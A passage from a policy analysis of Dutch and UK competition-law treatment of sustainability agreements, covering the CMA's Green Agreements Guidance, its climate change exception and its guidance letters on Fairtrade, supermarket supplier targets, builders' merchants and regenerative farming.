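The ACM says it had issued three more clearances by late July 2026. Thrift shops may work together to strengthen their position in textile reuse and recycling. The maritime sector may cooperate on building ships that do less harm to the environment, and clothing companies may jointly study the effects of charging customers for returns. Studying these charges is much more cautious than agreeing to introduce them, which would come close to price fixing.

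### Would these agreements have been lawful anyway?

Wolters Kluwer's criticism is that the cases the ACM assessed under its drafts would most likely have fallen outside the prohibition without them. The grounds that the ACM gave largely support this, and the same is true of the later letters:

| Agreement | Ground for clearance | Did it need the more lenient Dutch approach? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon storage | Ordinary exemption, with environmental damage as an extra ground | No |
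| Garden centres | Not anticompetitive | No |
| Commercial waste | Compliance with a binding rule | Possibly |
| Coffee capsules | No appreciable restriction | No |
| Natural stone | No appreciable restriction | No |
| Metals | No appreciable restriction | No |
| Brick pallets | No appreciable restriction | No |

The carbon storage agreement is the one small exception to the criticism as Wolters Kluwer put it. The ACM thought the agreement might well restrict competition and so needed an exemption, but it qualified for an ordinary one.

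The waste collectors' agreement is the only one in the table for which the policy rule may have made a difference. The collectors wanted to enforce a national requirement, so the Commission's exclusion for treaties would not have covered them. They could still have argued that their agreement removed a choice that almost none of their customers could lawfully make. That argument is fairly strong, and the ACM relied on a version of it for the few customers who had no legal duty.

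Most of the debate between the ACM and the Commission was about the policy for environmental damage, but none of the seven agreements depended on that policy. None of them left customers clearly worse off to benefit everyone else, either.

The letters may still have been useful. A lawyer who hears that producers of 90% of coffee capsules want to share costs, or that hundreds of shops want to exclude certain growers, has good reason to be nervous. Hirst considers the ACM's advice critical to the progress of the carbon storage plan. The agreements were also lawful partly because of how the firms had designed them. The coffee companies, for example, had arranged for an outsider to calculate the contributions as a precaution, and the ACM might have answered differently if they had not.

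The reason firms have not brought bolder plans is less clear, and the published letters fit two possible explanations. Snoep, as reported by Wolters Kluwer, said that sustainability agreements are a great idea in theory but difficult to put into practice, and that many fail early for reasons unrelated to competition law. He did not expect ground-breaking cases under the current guidelines. Another possibility is that the ACM offers too little to the firms that most need its leniency. If an agreement raises prices without fully compensating buyers, the ACM can promise to take no action against it, but the firms still risk damages claims and an investigation by the Commission. They may decide not to apply, or drop the plan before anyone outside the company hears of it.

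Snoep saw one advantage in the lack of spectacular cases, which is that companies can no longer blame competition law when a green plan fails. That is fair for plans like the coffee companies', but the paint makers could still reasonably blame competition law.

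## The UK Green Agreements Guidance

The CMA's Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023, which followed a draft published that February, distinguishes agreements that cut carbon dioxide emissions from those with other environmental benefits. An agreement between British paint makers might qualify for an exemption if it cut these emissions, but they would be no better off than Dutch paint makers if it made a river cleaner. Unlike the ACM, the CMA did not have to follow the Commission's view of Article 101, because the UK has left the EU and the CMA now applies only British competition law. *UK CMA Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (Dolmans, Holland and colleagues, 2023) traces the CMA's approach to the Dutch drafts, which had covered environmental damage in general.

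### Environmental goals only

The CMA's guidance covers agreements between competitors that aim to reduce the harm economic activity does to the environment, or to help the transition to environmental sustainability. These agreements may concern air and water quality, biodiversity, waste or greenhouse gases. The guidance does not cover human rights, living wages or animal welfare. According to Freshfields' *Antitrust & ESG* (2023), firms that pursue such social goals can use neither the open-door policy nor its protections.

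The CMA would therefore have had no procedure for some of the agreements that other authorities examined, such as the Belgian plan on living wages for banana workers. The Dutch chicken agreement would have been hard to classify, because it was mainly about animal welfare but also reduced ammonia and fine dust.

An agreement with a social goal can still be lawful, but the firms have to assess it themselves under the CMA's general guidance on cooperation between competitors, published in August 2023. Dolmans and colleagues suggest that the principles for green agreements could apply to any agreement that overcomes a market failure or a first-mover disadvantage. This is plausible for most of the guidance, which explains ordinary competition law with green examples, but much less so for the special rule on climate change, which the CMA justifies with reasons specific to climate change.

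Some agreements, such as joint research into cleaner engines, fall under both sets of guidance. Under the draft, the CMA would have applied whichever text matched the agreement's "centre of gravity". It now lets firms rely on the more favourable text, as the Commission does.

### Agreements that need no exemption

The CMA considers many green agreements unlikely to break the law. Its examples include non-binding industry targets, shared systems for monitoring firms' own targets, and projects that none of the firms could carry out alone. Firms can also agree on standards, under conditions that broadly match the EU's soft safe harbour, according to Pinsent Masons' *CMA guidance to help businesses collaborate on environmental sustainability*.

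The CMA's guidance also covers agreements between investors, which the Commission's sustainability chapter does not specifically mention. Shareholders may agree to vote for a company's environmental policies or to lobby for them. They may do the same at several competing companies, as long as the policies lead only to the kinds of agreement that the CMA considers low-risk, because investors could otherwise arrange a cartel among those companies.

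The CMA is fairly lenient toward collective withdrawal, in which competitors agree to buy only from sustainable suppliers or not to serve customers that damage the environment. Such agreements resemble boycotts, which can restrict competition by object. The CMA's *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) distinguished them from the usual unlawful boycott because they aim to remove unsustainable products from the supply chain, not to remove a competitor. In the final text, the CMA still considers them unlikely to restrict competition by object, but firms will usually have to examine their effects. An agreement between insurers not to cover new fossil fuel projects could then qualify for an exemption.

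One collaboration can have both lawful and unlawful parts. The CMA took its example from the Car Emissions case, in which the European Commission fined car manufacturers for agreeing to limit the cleaning of exhaust gases. The Commission also sent them a letter listing conduct that it saw no reason to investigate further, such as standardising the filler neck for AdBlue, the fluid that cleans the exhaust, and jointly developing software for dosing it. The letter was a form of informal clearance, though it came only after years of investigation.

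### The general rule and the exception for climate change

When a green agreement restricts competition, the CMA normally applies the fair share condition much as the Commission does. Only benefits to the product's UK consumers count, and they must outweigh the harm to those consumers. The CMA explains in a footnote to its draft that this rule comes from a concern about trading competition off against other public goals and leaving some consumers worse off. Don and Schinkel raised the same concern in the Dutch debate.

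The CMA makes an exception for climate change agreements, which help to combat or mitigate climate change. Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements* quotes the final text, which lets firms count the climate benefits to all UK consumers "rather than apportioning" them between the product's buyers and everyone else.

The CMA gives the example of an agreement between delivery companies to switch to electric vehicles. Lower carbon dioxide emissions benefit everyone in the UK, including people who never order a parcel. The companies can weigh all of this benefit against any harm from the agreement.

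Suppose the switch costs delivery customers £60 million a year in higher prices, and half of UK consumers use these companies. The reduction in emissions is worth £70 million a year to UK consumers, spread evenly among them. Under the general rule, only the customers' half of that benefit, £35 million, would count, so the agreement would fail. Under the exception, the full £70 million counts, so it passes.

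The companies must still meet the other three conditions for an exemption. They need evidence that too few customers would pay for electric delivery if only one company offered it. "Meaningful" competition must also remain, whereas the draft required only some competition. The companies should meet this condition easily if they still compete on price and speed. The CMA accepts that an agreement may eliminate competition for a limited time.

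The benefits must also be in line with binding legal requirements or well-established targets, such as those in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The ACM's drafts had a similar requirement. Ashurst's *New UK Green Agreements Guidance published* notes that the CMA removed a reference to the UK's binding climate targets from its definition of a climate change agreement. Firms can therefore more easily argue that their agreement fits the definition, but they still need a recognised target when they seek an exemption.

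Pinsent Masons considers the EU more permissive than the UK in one respect, because the Commission has an exclusion for agreements to comply with binding treaties. This exclusion probably helps little with climate change, since the Paris Agreement does not specify which vans delivery companies must buy. If the companies also operated in the EU, their agreement could be lawful in the UK but unlawful there.

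### What a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth

The result depends heavily on how firms value lower emissions. The CMA counts only benefits to UK consumers, who make up less than 1% of the world's population. If avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide prevented £200 of damage worldwide, an equal share for each person would give UK consumers less than £2. On that basis, hardly any agreement that raised prices noticeably would pass, even under the exception.

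The CMA does not seem to intend this. In its draft, it suggested converting emissions into money with carbon prices, such as the price of an allowance under the UK Emissions Trading Scheme. That price reflects the cost of cutting emissions under the scheme's cap, whoever benefits. If firms can apply it to every tonne, the restriction to UK consumers has little effect. Dolmans and colleagues doubt that such prices represent the full environmental cost, and suggest that the UK may need to count benefits abroad, through legislation if necessary.

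Many products sold in the UK are made in factories abroad, and the CMA presumes that UK consumers benefit when an agreement reduces those factories' greenhouse gas emissions. According to Freshfields, the firms still have to quantify the benefit and show that it exceeds the harm.

Firms do not always need exact figures. A description may be enough if an agreement raises prices very little and its benefits are obviously large. When firms do have to calculate, the choice of discount rate can decide the case, because customers pay now and most climate benefits come decades later. A benefit of £100 million in 50 years' time is worth about £18 million today at a discount rate of 3.5% a year, but about £48 million at 1.5%. The CMA warned in its draft that traditional discounting may undervalue future environmental benefits, and invited firms to discuss their method with it.

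### The reasons for the exception

The CMA points to the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change", a phrase from the final text that Oxera's *Green agreements* quotes. More specifically, it gives these reasons:

- the scale of the risk and the need for urgent action, including long-term effects that nobody can measure once the climate passes certain tipping points
- the degree of public concern
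- the UK's binding national and international commitments

The commitments are the most convincing reason. Don had argued that making buyers pay for benefits to others was a political decision for the government. When Parliament set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, it made at least part of that decision, though it did not say that parcel customers should pay for electric vans. Public concern is a weaker reason because it can fade while emissions remain just as harmful. The scale of the threat shows why society needs lower emissions, but a government could also achieve them with a tax or regulation.

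In its draft, the CMA also argued that if only the benefits to the firms' own customers counted, the law could block an agreement that would overcome the first-mover disadvantage. This is true, but it applies equally to the example of the paint makers and their river.

### Mixed agreements

Electric vans also make city air cleaner, which is an environmental benefit but not a climate benefit. The final guidance, unlike the draft, has a category for agreements with both kinds of benefit. Stephenson Harwood's *A green light or a cautious approach* gives the CMA's example of book publishers that agree to use only recycled paper. This may reduce emissions and protect forests and wildlife.

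In a mixed agreement, firms value the climate benefits under the exception and the other benefits under the general rule. They then add the two and compare the total with the harm. Suppose that cleaner air from the electric vans is worth £20 million a year, also spread evenly among UK consumers:

| Method | Climate benefits that count | Cleaner air that counts | Balance after £60 million harm |
|---|---|---|---|
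| General rule for everything | £35 million | £10 million | −£15 million |
| CMA rule for mixed agreements | £70 million | £10 million | +£20 million |
| The same rule, if the climate benefits are worth only £45 million | £45 million | £10 million | −£5 million |

In the last row, UK consumers as a whole gain £65 million, which is more than the £60 million harm. The agreement fails because £10 million of the benefit from cleaner air goes to people who are not customers. Firms therefore have good reason to classify as much of the benefit as possible as climate benefit. Freshfields expects that separating climate benefits from other environmental benefits may be difficult in practice. A forest, for instance, both stores carbon and shelters wildlife.

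### The CMA's answer on biodiversity

Many respondents to the consultation asked the CMA to treat the loss of species and habitats the same way as climate change. Holmes (2023), in a joint response with the environmental law charity ClientEarth, wanted the exception to cover other "systemic existential threats", including the degradation of ecosystems.

The CMA refused but promised to keep the question under review. It accepted that fighting biodiversity loss is similar in many respects to fighting climate change, but said that biodiversity loss has more diverse causes.

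That is a weak reason, because the number of causes does not determine whose benefits should count. It may make the benefits harder to measure, since a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a firm emits it, while the value of a hectare of wetland depends on where it is. But the CMA could address this by requiring better evidence. The CMA may really have been cautious, because extending the exception to biodiversity agreements would make it harder to refuse agreements for cleaner rivers or less plastic. It does not seem to have changed the guidance since October 2023, so the exception still covers only climate change.

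### The doubt raised by Sainsbury's v Mastercard

The CMA's exception may conflict with a UK Supreme Court judgment. On every card payment, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank and recovers it from the shop. Sainsbury's and other retailers sued over these fees. In June 2020 the Supreme Court held in *Sainsbury's v Mastercard* that benefits to one set of consumers should not offset harm to a different set, so benefits to cardholders could not make up for the harm to retailers.

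The delivery companies would seem to do something similar if they set benefits to the whole country against harm to their customers. In a footnote to its draft, the CMA replied that the two groups in the Mastercard case were essentially separate. Climate benefits go to society as a whole, which includes the customers who pay more.

This shows that delivery customers receive some of the benefit, but not that they receive enough. In the example they pay £60 million and get back £35 million, not counting cleaner air. The other £35 million goes to people who do not use the delivery companies and so pay nothing for the agreement. A judge could accept that the groups overlap and still count only the customers' share, as the Commission does.

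The CMA could also argue that delivery companies cannot limit a climate benefit to their own customers, whereas a card company can reward cardholders without giving retailers anything. The Competition Act uses the phrase "fair share" and does not expressly require full compensation. These arguments are respectable, but a lower court would have to reconcile them with what the Supreme Court said.

Clifford Chance (2023) called for the government to clarify whose benefits count, because of the risk of private lawsuits. In its draft, the CMA said it would not prioritise enforcement against climate change agreements that met the guidance, even if its reading of the law was wrong. This is close to what the ACM offers under its policy rule, and it leaves firms equally exposed to claims from their customers.

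### The open-door policy step by step

Firms that remain unsure after reading the guidance can ask the CMA for its view. They do not have to show that their question is novel, as they would in Brussels. The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Self-assessment.** The firms first compare their agreement with the guidance and identify the points on which they need help. In a submission guide of April 2024, the CMA suggests what to cover. It asks, for example, what would happen without the agreement, what the firms have already tried on their own, whether customers would pay for a greener product, and roughly how large the firms' market shares are.
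2. **First contact.** The firms can discuss their idea with the CMA before they apply, and the CMA may comment on a draft of the request. A trade association, a non-governmental organisation or another representative can apply for them.
3. **Acceptance.** The CMA decides whether to take the request. It does not guarantee an answer or set itself a deadline, though firms can explain why they need one by a certain date. It also asks whether they have approached another authority, and whether a related agreement is under investigation or before a court.
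4. **Review.** The CMA carries out what it calls a "light touch review", in proportion to the agreement's size, complexity and likely impact. It uses public information and what the firms supply. In regulated sectors, such as energy or telecoms, it consults the regulator.
5. **Discussion and adjustments.** The CMA explains any concerns and possible solutions. Under the draft, firms had to make the necessary changes before putting the agreement into practice.
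6. **Publication.** The CMA publishes its guidance after the firms have commented on what is confidential. They need credible reasons for removing passages, delaying publication or preventing it.
7. **Later changes.** The firms keep the agreement under review. If an important fact or assumption changes, for example because two of the companies merge, they may have to adapt it.

The light review makes it cheaper to ask for guidance, which matters for small firms. But the CMA hears mainly from the firms that want the agreement, and customers who may pay more have no regular opportunity to contradict them. The main safeguard is that firms can lose their protection from fines if they hide relevant information.

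### What the CMA promises

The CMA gives some assurance even to firms that do not ask for its view. Pinsent Masons quotes it as saying it "does not expect to" act against agreements that clearly correspond to the principles in the guidance. This assurance is slightly weaker than the one in the draft, where the CMA said it would not act. It is also broader, because the draft required an agreement to match one of the examples as well as the principles.

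Firms that obtain informal guidance get more:

| Situation | What the CMA undertakes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The firms follow the guidance without asking | It does not expect to take enforcement action | The agreement clearly corresponds to the principles in the guidance |
| The CMA has given informal guidance | It does not expect to take enforcement action | It raised no concerns, or the firms have dealt with them |
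| The CMA investigates later and finds a breach | It will not fine the firms or seek to disqualify their directors | The firms did not withhold relevant information that would have made a material difference |

The promise about directors was new in the final text. If a company breaches competition law, a British court can ban a director from running companies for up to 15 years. The executive who signs the agreement would bear a ban personally, whereas the company can pay a fine, so this promise may reassure decision-makers more than protection from fines would.

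Pinsent Masons warns that the CMA may also withdraw its promise not to fine firms if their agreement no longer fits the guidance because circumstances have changed and they have not adapted it. For example, if the government required all delivery vans to be electric from 2030, the companies' agreement would add little from then on, and they would have to reconsider any restriction that raises prices.

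The assurances come only from the CMA, but several sector regulators can also enforce competition law, and JD Supra's *Environmental sustainability agreements* points out that the assurances do not bind them. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and insurers, has said it is likely to take the guidance into account. Customers can still sue for damages, though the CMA may seek to intervene if it gave informal guidance on the agreement. A competition lawyer quoted in Taylor's *CMA Guidance on Green Agreements only goes so far* thought the guidance "may not make much difference".

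### Growth as the new priority

When the CMA drafted its guidance, it had proposed helping the transition to net zero as one of its priorities for the following three years. In November 2025 it instead adopted economic growth and household prosperity as its goals for 2026 to 2029 (CMA, 2025). None of its five strategic objectives mentions the environment, but the CMA does promise to step up action to enable "legitimate, pro-growth business collaboration", and it repeats this promise in its *Annual plan 2026 to 2027*.

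White & Case's *CMA Charts a New Course for 2026/27* says the CMA wants to make collaboration easier, particularly for environmental agreements and in the eight priority sectors of the government's Industrial Strategy, which include clean energy and digital technology. The CMA's web page *Working with other businesses on environmental sustainability initiatives* (January 2026) still offers the open-door policy and reminds firms that the CMA has taken enforcement action over electric vehicle chargepoints and vehicle recycling.

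The strategy may influence which requests the CMA accepts, although it does not change the legal test. An agreement to buy electric equipment together fits the new goals well, because it can lower costs and encourage investment. An agreement that raises household bills to reduce emissions fits them less well, even though the climate exception exists for that kind of agreement. The CMA can choose which requests it takes, so firms with such a plan would benefit from emphasising innovation or later savings as well as the climate.

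### Guidance beyond the environment

The CMA has also begun to say more about other kinds of cooperation. In August 2025 it published general guidance on working with other businesses, which Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority released guidance on collaborating with other businesses* (2025) reports refers firms to specific material on green agreements, higher education and combination therapies, in which patients take several medicines together. In January 2026 the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, wrote to the government explaining the CMA's approach to mergers and partnerships in television (*CMA Response to DCMS letter re television and advertising markets*, 2026). Broadcasters can use her letter to understand that approach, but it does not clear any particular agreement.

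The invitation in the annual plan goes further and could in principle help firms with no environmental goal. According to White & Case, sectors can approach the CMA if they have concrete evidence that fear of competition law is preventing useful collaboration, and the CMA may then provide comfort or guidance. Firms would probably also have to show that their plan supports growth.

The CMA has tied its published procedure and its promises on fines and directors to environmental agreements, and does not seem to have extended them to other sectors. Firms that jointly plan to make safer products, for example, can ask the CMA for a conversation, but they would have to negotiate what protection its answer would give them.

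## The UK guidance letters

The CMA published four guidance letters between December 2023 and January 2026 and did not object to any of the plans. Its web page listed no others in May 2026, and none seems to have followed by early December.

### Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa

Fairtrade certifies farmers who meet its environmental and social standards. Buyers pay these farmers at least a minimum price, plus a premium that goes into a communal fund. The Fairtrade Foundation, which licenses the label in the UK, wanted supermarkets to commit to buying extra bananas, coffee or cocoa from a selected pool of producers for three to five years. With secure sales, the farmers could afford to plant trees or use less synthetic fertiliser.

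Competitors who announce their future purchases reveal some of their plans, and a promise to buy a minimum volume limits their freedom. The CMA (2023) did not think either problem was serious. The plan would cover less than 15% of UK banana imports, 10% of cocoa imports and 5% of coffee imports. Supermarkets would not tell each other how much they bought above the minimum, and each would set its own shop prices. The CMA expected no appreciable effect on competition, so it did not need to consider an exemption.

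The CMA assessed only the new commitments and treated the existing Fairtrade system as background. It therefore did not examine the minimum price that the supermarkets all accept for what they buy, which may raise a harder question.

The CMA wrote that it "does not expect to take enforcement action". Even if it later found a breach, it would not fine Fairtrade or the companies that had carried out the plan, unless they had withheld important information. If the plan grew to cover a material part of the market, the CMA would have to reassess it, and its assurance about enforcement would lapse.

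According to the Fairtrade Foundation's *Leading businesses support Fairtrade’s Shared Impact Initiative*, companies later signed a joint statement pledging to explore longer-term sourcing. That is weaker than a promise to buy, though some retailers may have made firmer commitments separately.

### Climate targets for supermarket suppliers

In November 2022 five British supermarket chains made a joint commitment with the environmental group WWF-UK. Suppliers responsible for at least half of the emissions from the goods and services each chain bought would have to set science-based targets by the end of 2025. These are targets for cutting emissions fast enough to limit global warming to 1.5°C. WWF-UK then proposed raising the share to 80% and adding rewards and penalties. The chains might offer better payment terms to suppliers that set targets and stop stocking products from those that did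 not.

WWF-UK applied in March 2023, when the CMA's guidance was still a draft, and received its letter a year later. The participating supermarkets sold about 60% of UK groceries, but the CMA (2024) saw little risk to competition between them because each would still set its own prices and choose its own products. It was more concerned about suppliers. It assumed that most suppliers with a target would try to meet it, so it considered the cost of cutting emissions as well as the cost of the paperwork. If only a few firms made a product and one could not afford these costs, shoppers might have less choice and pay higher prices.

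The main safeguard was that each supermarket would decide which suppliers needed targets and how to reward or penalise them. Supermarkets want several suppliers to choose from, and could leave those that were not ready in the remaining 20%. The CMA also consulted the Groceries Code Adjudicator, which oversees how supermarkets treat their suppliers, but it did not consult the suppliers. It expected the supermarkets to take account of suppliers' feedback and to return to the CMA if they received credible evidence of significant harm. The supermarkets might then have to exempt a product from the plan.

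The CMA considered significant harm unlikely but could not rule out some harm, so it examined whether the plan could qualify for an exemption. It applied the climate change exception and estimated the climate benefits to all UK consumers as follows:

1. WWF-UK expected the higher target to prevent about 12 million tonnes of emissions a year by 2030 if every UK grocery retailer took part.
2. The CMA reduced this to about 7 million tonnes because the participants had only 60% of the market.
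3. It valued each tonne at £294, the Treasury's central figure for 2030, and arrived at about £2.2 billion for that year.

The CMA used the full Treasury value for every tonne and did not reduce it to the UK's small share of the global benefit.

The estimate is rough, and the CMA warned that the actual benefits would probably be lower, since some suppliers would cut emissions anyway and others would miss their targets. It had no comparable figure for the costs, but concluded that the benefits would at least equal the harm, largely because it expected little harm. The plan probably did not need the exception, because even if the supermarkets' own customers received only 60% of the benefits, that would still be about £1.3 billion.

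The CMA promised not to fine WWF-UK or the supermarkets, but reserved the right to withdraw this protection for the future if they failed to make necessary changes. The CMA's *Informal guidance on WWF's proposal* (2024) adds that parts of the plan might change or be replaced by other initiatives for reasons unrelated to the guidance.

### One rating service for builders' merchants

Builders' merchants buy materials from manufacturers and sell them to construction firms. Some pay a specialist company to check their suppliers' environmental and social records (supply chain assurance). The Builders Merchants Federation, a trade association with about 1,000 member companies, wanted to recommend a single provider to the whole industry. Suppliers would answer one questionnaire instead of several, and merchants could compare them on one platform. The federation chose Verisio, which already worked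 for Travis Perkins, the UK's largest distributor of building materials and a founding member of the federation's sustainability working group.

The CMA (2025) feared that the recommendation would shut out Verisio's competitors, even though merchants could ignore it. Merchants want the platform with the most suppliers, and suppliers want the one with the most merchants. Once both groups had joined Verisio, few would switch to a cheaper service on their own, so Verisio could raise its charges or let its service get worse.

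The federation applied in February 2024 and submitted a revised plan that June. After discussions with the CMA, it added these steps:

- It would hold a competition for the role of recommended provider within 24 months, and repeat it at reasonable intervals.
- It would make the questionnaire available to everyone, including Verisio's competitors.
- Suppliers could transfer their completed assessments to another provider at no extra cost.
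- Merchants could do the same with the information about their supply chains.

According to Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on environmental cooperation in the UK construction*, this appears to be the first time an applicant has submitted a revised proposal. The changes addressed the CMA's concern, since a platform has less power over customers who can take their data elsewhere. The CMA thought the changes made significant harm unlikely, but because they might not work fully in practice, it also considered an exemption.

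The federation estimated that merchants and suppliers would save between £3.3 million and £15.5 million a year, depending on which group would otherwise use several platforms. The CMA repeated the calculation with more cautious assumptions, including a 10% rise in charges if there was only one recommended platform, and still found savings of £0.2 million to £1.7 million.

It then estimated that if the platform helped building-material manufacturers reach their emissions targets one month sooner, emissions would fall by 60,000 tonnes a year by 2030. At a net benefit of about £200 per tonne, that would be worth £12 million, or around £10 million after allowing for higher charges. The one-month gain is an assumption, so the figure shows only that a small acceleration would be valuable.

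Because the plan had other environmental benefits, the CMA treated it as a mixed agreement and applied the climate change exception to the climate benefits. Again, the outcome probably did not depend on the exception, since even the cautious estimate of savings was positive without any climate benefits. Boyce (2025) reports in *Nod for UK building-sector climate cooperation deal lifts lid on CMA's thinking* that the CMA agreed the environmental benefits outweighed the risks. But the CMA itself wrote only that the plan "could be capable of satisfying" the conditions for an exemption.

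The letter of March 2025 came with several conditions. The federation has to carry out the added steps, make sure non-members get equal terms, and monitor Verisio's prices and quality. Merchants must not see which suppliers their competitors use. The CMA promised not to fine the federation but did not mention the merchants, whereas its promises in the earlier letters also covered the supermarkets.

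### Joint funding of regenerative farming

Regenerative farming aims to restore soil and nature while producing food, for instance by growing cover crops that protect the soil between harvests. Better soil can give a food company more reliable supplies, a water company cleaner rivers and a council fewer floods, but each may be unwilling to pay for it alone. The consultancy 3Keel set up Landscape Enterprise Networks with Nestlé in 2020 so that such organisations could share the cost. In the East of England, for example, Anglian Water, Cereal Partners UK and West Northamptonshire Council have funded farms together. Pilot projects have paid more than £21 million to over 350 farmers since 2021.

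3Keel asked the CMA about new procedures for expanding the scheme, which work roughly as follows:

1. 3Keel identifies organisations that depend on the land in a region and asks which environmental measures they want to fund.
2. Intermediaries, such as grain merchants or river charities, collect proposals from farmers.
3. 3Keel scores the proposals and allocates them to funders, so the funders do not have to negotiate with each other.
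4. The funders, the intermediary and the farmer sign a contract. Everyone who funds a particular measure pays the same price for it.

Competitors can therefore meet on both sides. Two food manufacturers may fund the same farm, and neighbouring farmers may offer the same measure.

### Sustainability as something firms compete on

3Keel argued that the scheme was the kind of agreement that the CMA considers unlikely to break the law. It said that most funders came from different industries, and that those that did compete were cooperating on the land, not on what they sold to customers.

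The CMA (2026) disagreed because firms can compete on sustainability itself. Customers may see it as part of a product's quality, and the CMA pointed out that Nestlé publicises its sustainability work on a web page where readers can sign up for marketing messages. The ACM had reasoned similarly about animal welfare in the chicken case.

Environmental cooperation is harder to defend as harmless when shoppers care about how products are made. If two cereal makers fund the same cover crops, neither can tell shoppers that its wheat comes from better-kept soil than the other's. The more shoppers care about soil, the more competition the firms may give up by working together. The firms would also find it harder to show that they needed to cooperate, since either might profit from acting alone.

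3Keel also relied on the CMA's view that firms may generally carry out projects together that none of them could carry out alone. The CMA replied that it could not apply this test in the abstract, because a large food company might be able to pay for a small project that a council could not afford. The exception for firms with a combined market share of up to 10% also depends on who takes part. The CMA therefore refused to place the whole scheme in its low-risk category, although individual projects might still belong there.

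For the same reason, it gave its view only on the scheme's framework and left participants to assess each joint purchase and sale themselves. It found the entry requirements for funders plausible, including a commitment of several years, which 3Keel justified by the cost of bringing in a new funder. 3Keel must not unreasonably exclude smaller businesses and must promote the scheme beyond the farmers and intermediaries it already knows.

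### Guide prices for farmers

For some measures, 3Keel gives farmers a guide price based on earlier prices in the scheme, government payment rates, and advice on the cost of labour and fuel. Farmers may charge more or less. 3Keel explained that many farmers have little experience of selling such measures, and that some had set prices so low that they could not carry out the work.

The CMA was concerned that a guide price could become a focal point, a price that competitors settle on without discussing it. In an invented example, three farmers can plant cover crops for £90, £100 and £110 a hectare. If none of them knows what the others will charge, the cheapest may offer £95 to be sure of winning. If all three have received a guide price of £120 and know that the others have too, each may ask for £120.

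An agreement among the farmers to use the guide price would probably restrict competition by object, but the CMA had seen no sign of one. The separate agreements between 3Keel and each farmer could still weaken competition. A UK block exemption covers many agreements between firms at different levels of the supply chain, but the CMA could not be sure it applied, because 3Keel might have more than 30% of the market for matching funders with farmers in a region.

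The CMA saw less risk where trades take place only once a year and different farmers take part each time. It saw more risk where 3Keel has a strong position, farmers offer much the same measure at similar cost, or participants have little experience of setting prices. Inexperience is also 3Keel's best reason for using guide prices, so the farmers who most need a guide price are the most likely to follow it.

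Guide prices could still be lawful as an ancillary restraint, a restriction without which the parties could not carry out an otherwise lawful agreement. Or they could qualify for an exemption. The CMA lacked the information to decide whether they were an ancillary restraint, and did not consider an exemption because 3Keel had not submitted its own assessment of the four conditions. It set these conditions instead:

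- Before each funding round, 3Keel should consider whether it needs guide prices, and use them only if the contracts would be impossible to carry out effectively without them.
- If it does need them, it should consider whether a price range would be enough.
- Farmers must understand that they can depart from the guide price, and must not be discouraged from doing so.
- 3Keel and the intermediaries must not tell farmers whether others follow the guide price, or how often.

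The word "impossible" makes the first condition strict. If farmers could work out a reasonable price from the government's published rates, 3Keel would have to stop issuing guide prices, even if those prices saved everyone time.

### Conflicts of interest and shared information

3Keel also works as a consultant for some of the funders. The CMA had no evidence that 3Keel favoured these clients but thought it might have a reason to, for instance by setting low guide prices for the measures they wanted or giving them their first choice of projects. 3Keel therefore has to adopt a conflict of interest policy, with examples for its staff, and general rules for matching funders with farmers.

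When funders sign a contract, they see the total budget for the region, who is funding which measure, and the price of each measure, but not how much of it each funder buys. The CMA thought competitors might be able to work out each other's purchases from this information, which matters more if they compete on sustainability. It advised that funders should see only what they need to understand their own purchase and its environmental effect. Staff outside the commercial departments, or an independent third party, could handle the remaining information.

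The letter does not cover these exchanges of information, so the advice on them is not a condition. The participants have to judge both the exchanges and the contracts case by case. 3Keel could itself be liable if it knowingly helped competitors to exchange sensitive information through it.

The CMA concluded that it did not expect to take enforcement action against the framework. It did not expressly rule out fines, as it had in the other letters. Its general guidance does rule them out, which presumably still protects 3Keel for the framework itself. A food company that joins a project gets no comparable assurance about the contract it signs. The letter also came late. 3Keel had applied before the new procedures began in February 2025 and received its answer in January 2026.

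### Who applies and how plans change

None of the applicants was one of the competing firms whose cooperation raised the question:

| Plan | Applicant | Exemption | Climate change exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairtrade purchases | Certification body | Not needed | Not used |
| Supplier climate targets | Environmental group | Plan could qualify | Applied |
| Rating service for merchants | Trade association | Plan could qualify | Applied to the climate benefits |
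| Regenerative farming | Consultancy that runs the scheme | Not assessed | Not used |

It can be easier for competitors to let an organiser apply for guidance, because only one organisation has to do the work and the companies attract less attention. For example, the CMA removed the names of the participating retailers from the published Fairtrade letter. But an organiser may not know the facts that the CMA's answer depends on. WWF-UK could not say which suppliers would need targets, and 3Keel did not yet know who would take part in the projects it was asking about.

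Only the builders' merchants' plan clearly changed before the CMA gave its view. For the supermarkets and 3Keel, the CMA mostly relied on conditions they would have to follow later. This is quicker than redesigning a plan, but the CMA depends on the participants to notice problems and report them.

### Have the letters avoided the hard cases?

Lawyers have criticised the letters for offering too little new guidance. Macfarlanes' *Narrowing the LENs* calls the 3Keel letter in some ways a missed opportunity. The scheme combined joint buying, joint selling and guide prices, so it came closer to the limits of the law than the earlier plans. Macfarlanes thinks businesses are still waiting for guidance that "truly moves the dial", as it had suggested they might be after the builders' merchants' letter.

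The criticism fairly describes the four letters. None of the plans resembles the earlier example of the delivery companies, whose customers would pay more than they got back. The CMA has applied the climate change exception twice, but both times it already expected little harm. It has not yet had to decide whether benefits to other people can justify a clear loss to customers.

Macfarlanes also gives the main reply, that the CMA could hardly approve projects without knowing their details. 3Keel had not argued that its guide prices were an ancillary restraint or met the conditions for an exemption. The reply is convincing for the individual contracts but less so for the guide prices, which were part of the framework. The CMA held several calls with 3Keel and sent it written questions, so it could presumably have asked for the missing assessment. The builders' merchants had sent their assessment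 two months after revising their plan.

An applicant may hesitate to argue for an exemption because doing so can look like admitting that its plan restricts competition. Macfarlanes advises firms to make the argument even if they think their plan is harmless. 3Keel could still return with a specific project and named funders, which would give the CMA much less reason to leave the question open.

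## What a clearance letter protects against and how often firms ask for one

When an authority clears an agreement, its promise covers only its own actions. The European Commission, the ACM and the CMA all promise, on certain conditions, not to fine firms that were open with them, but they cannot stop a customer from suing or a court from finding the agreement unlawful.

### The three offers compared

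| | European Commission | ACM | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals covered | Any, if the legal question is novel | Environmental and social | Environmental only |
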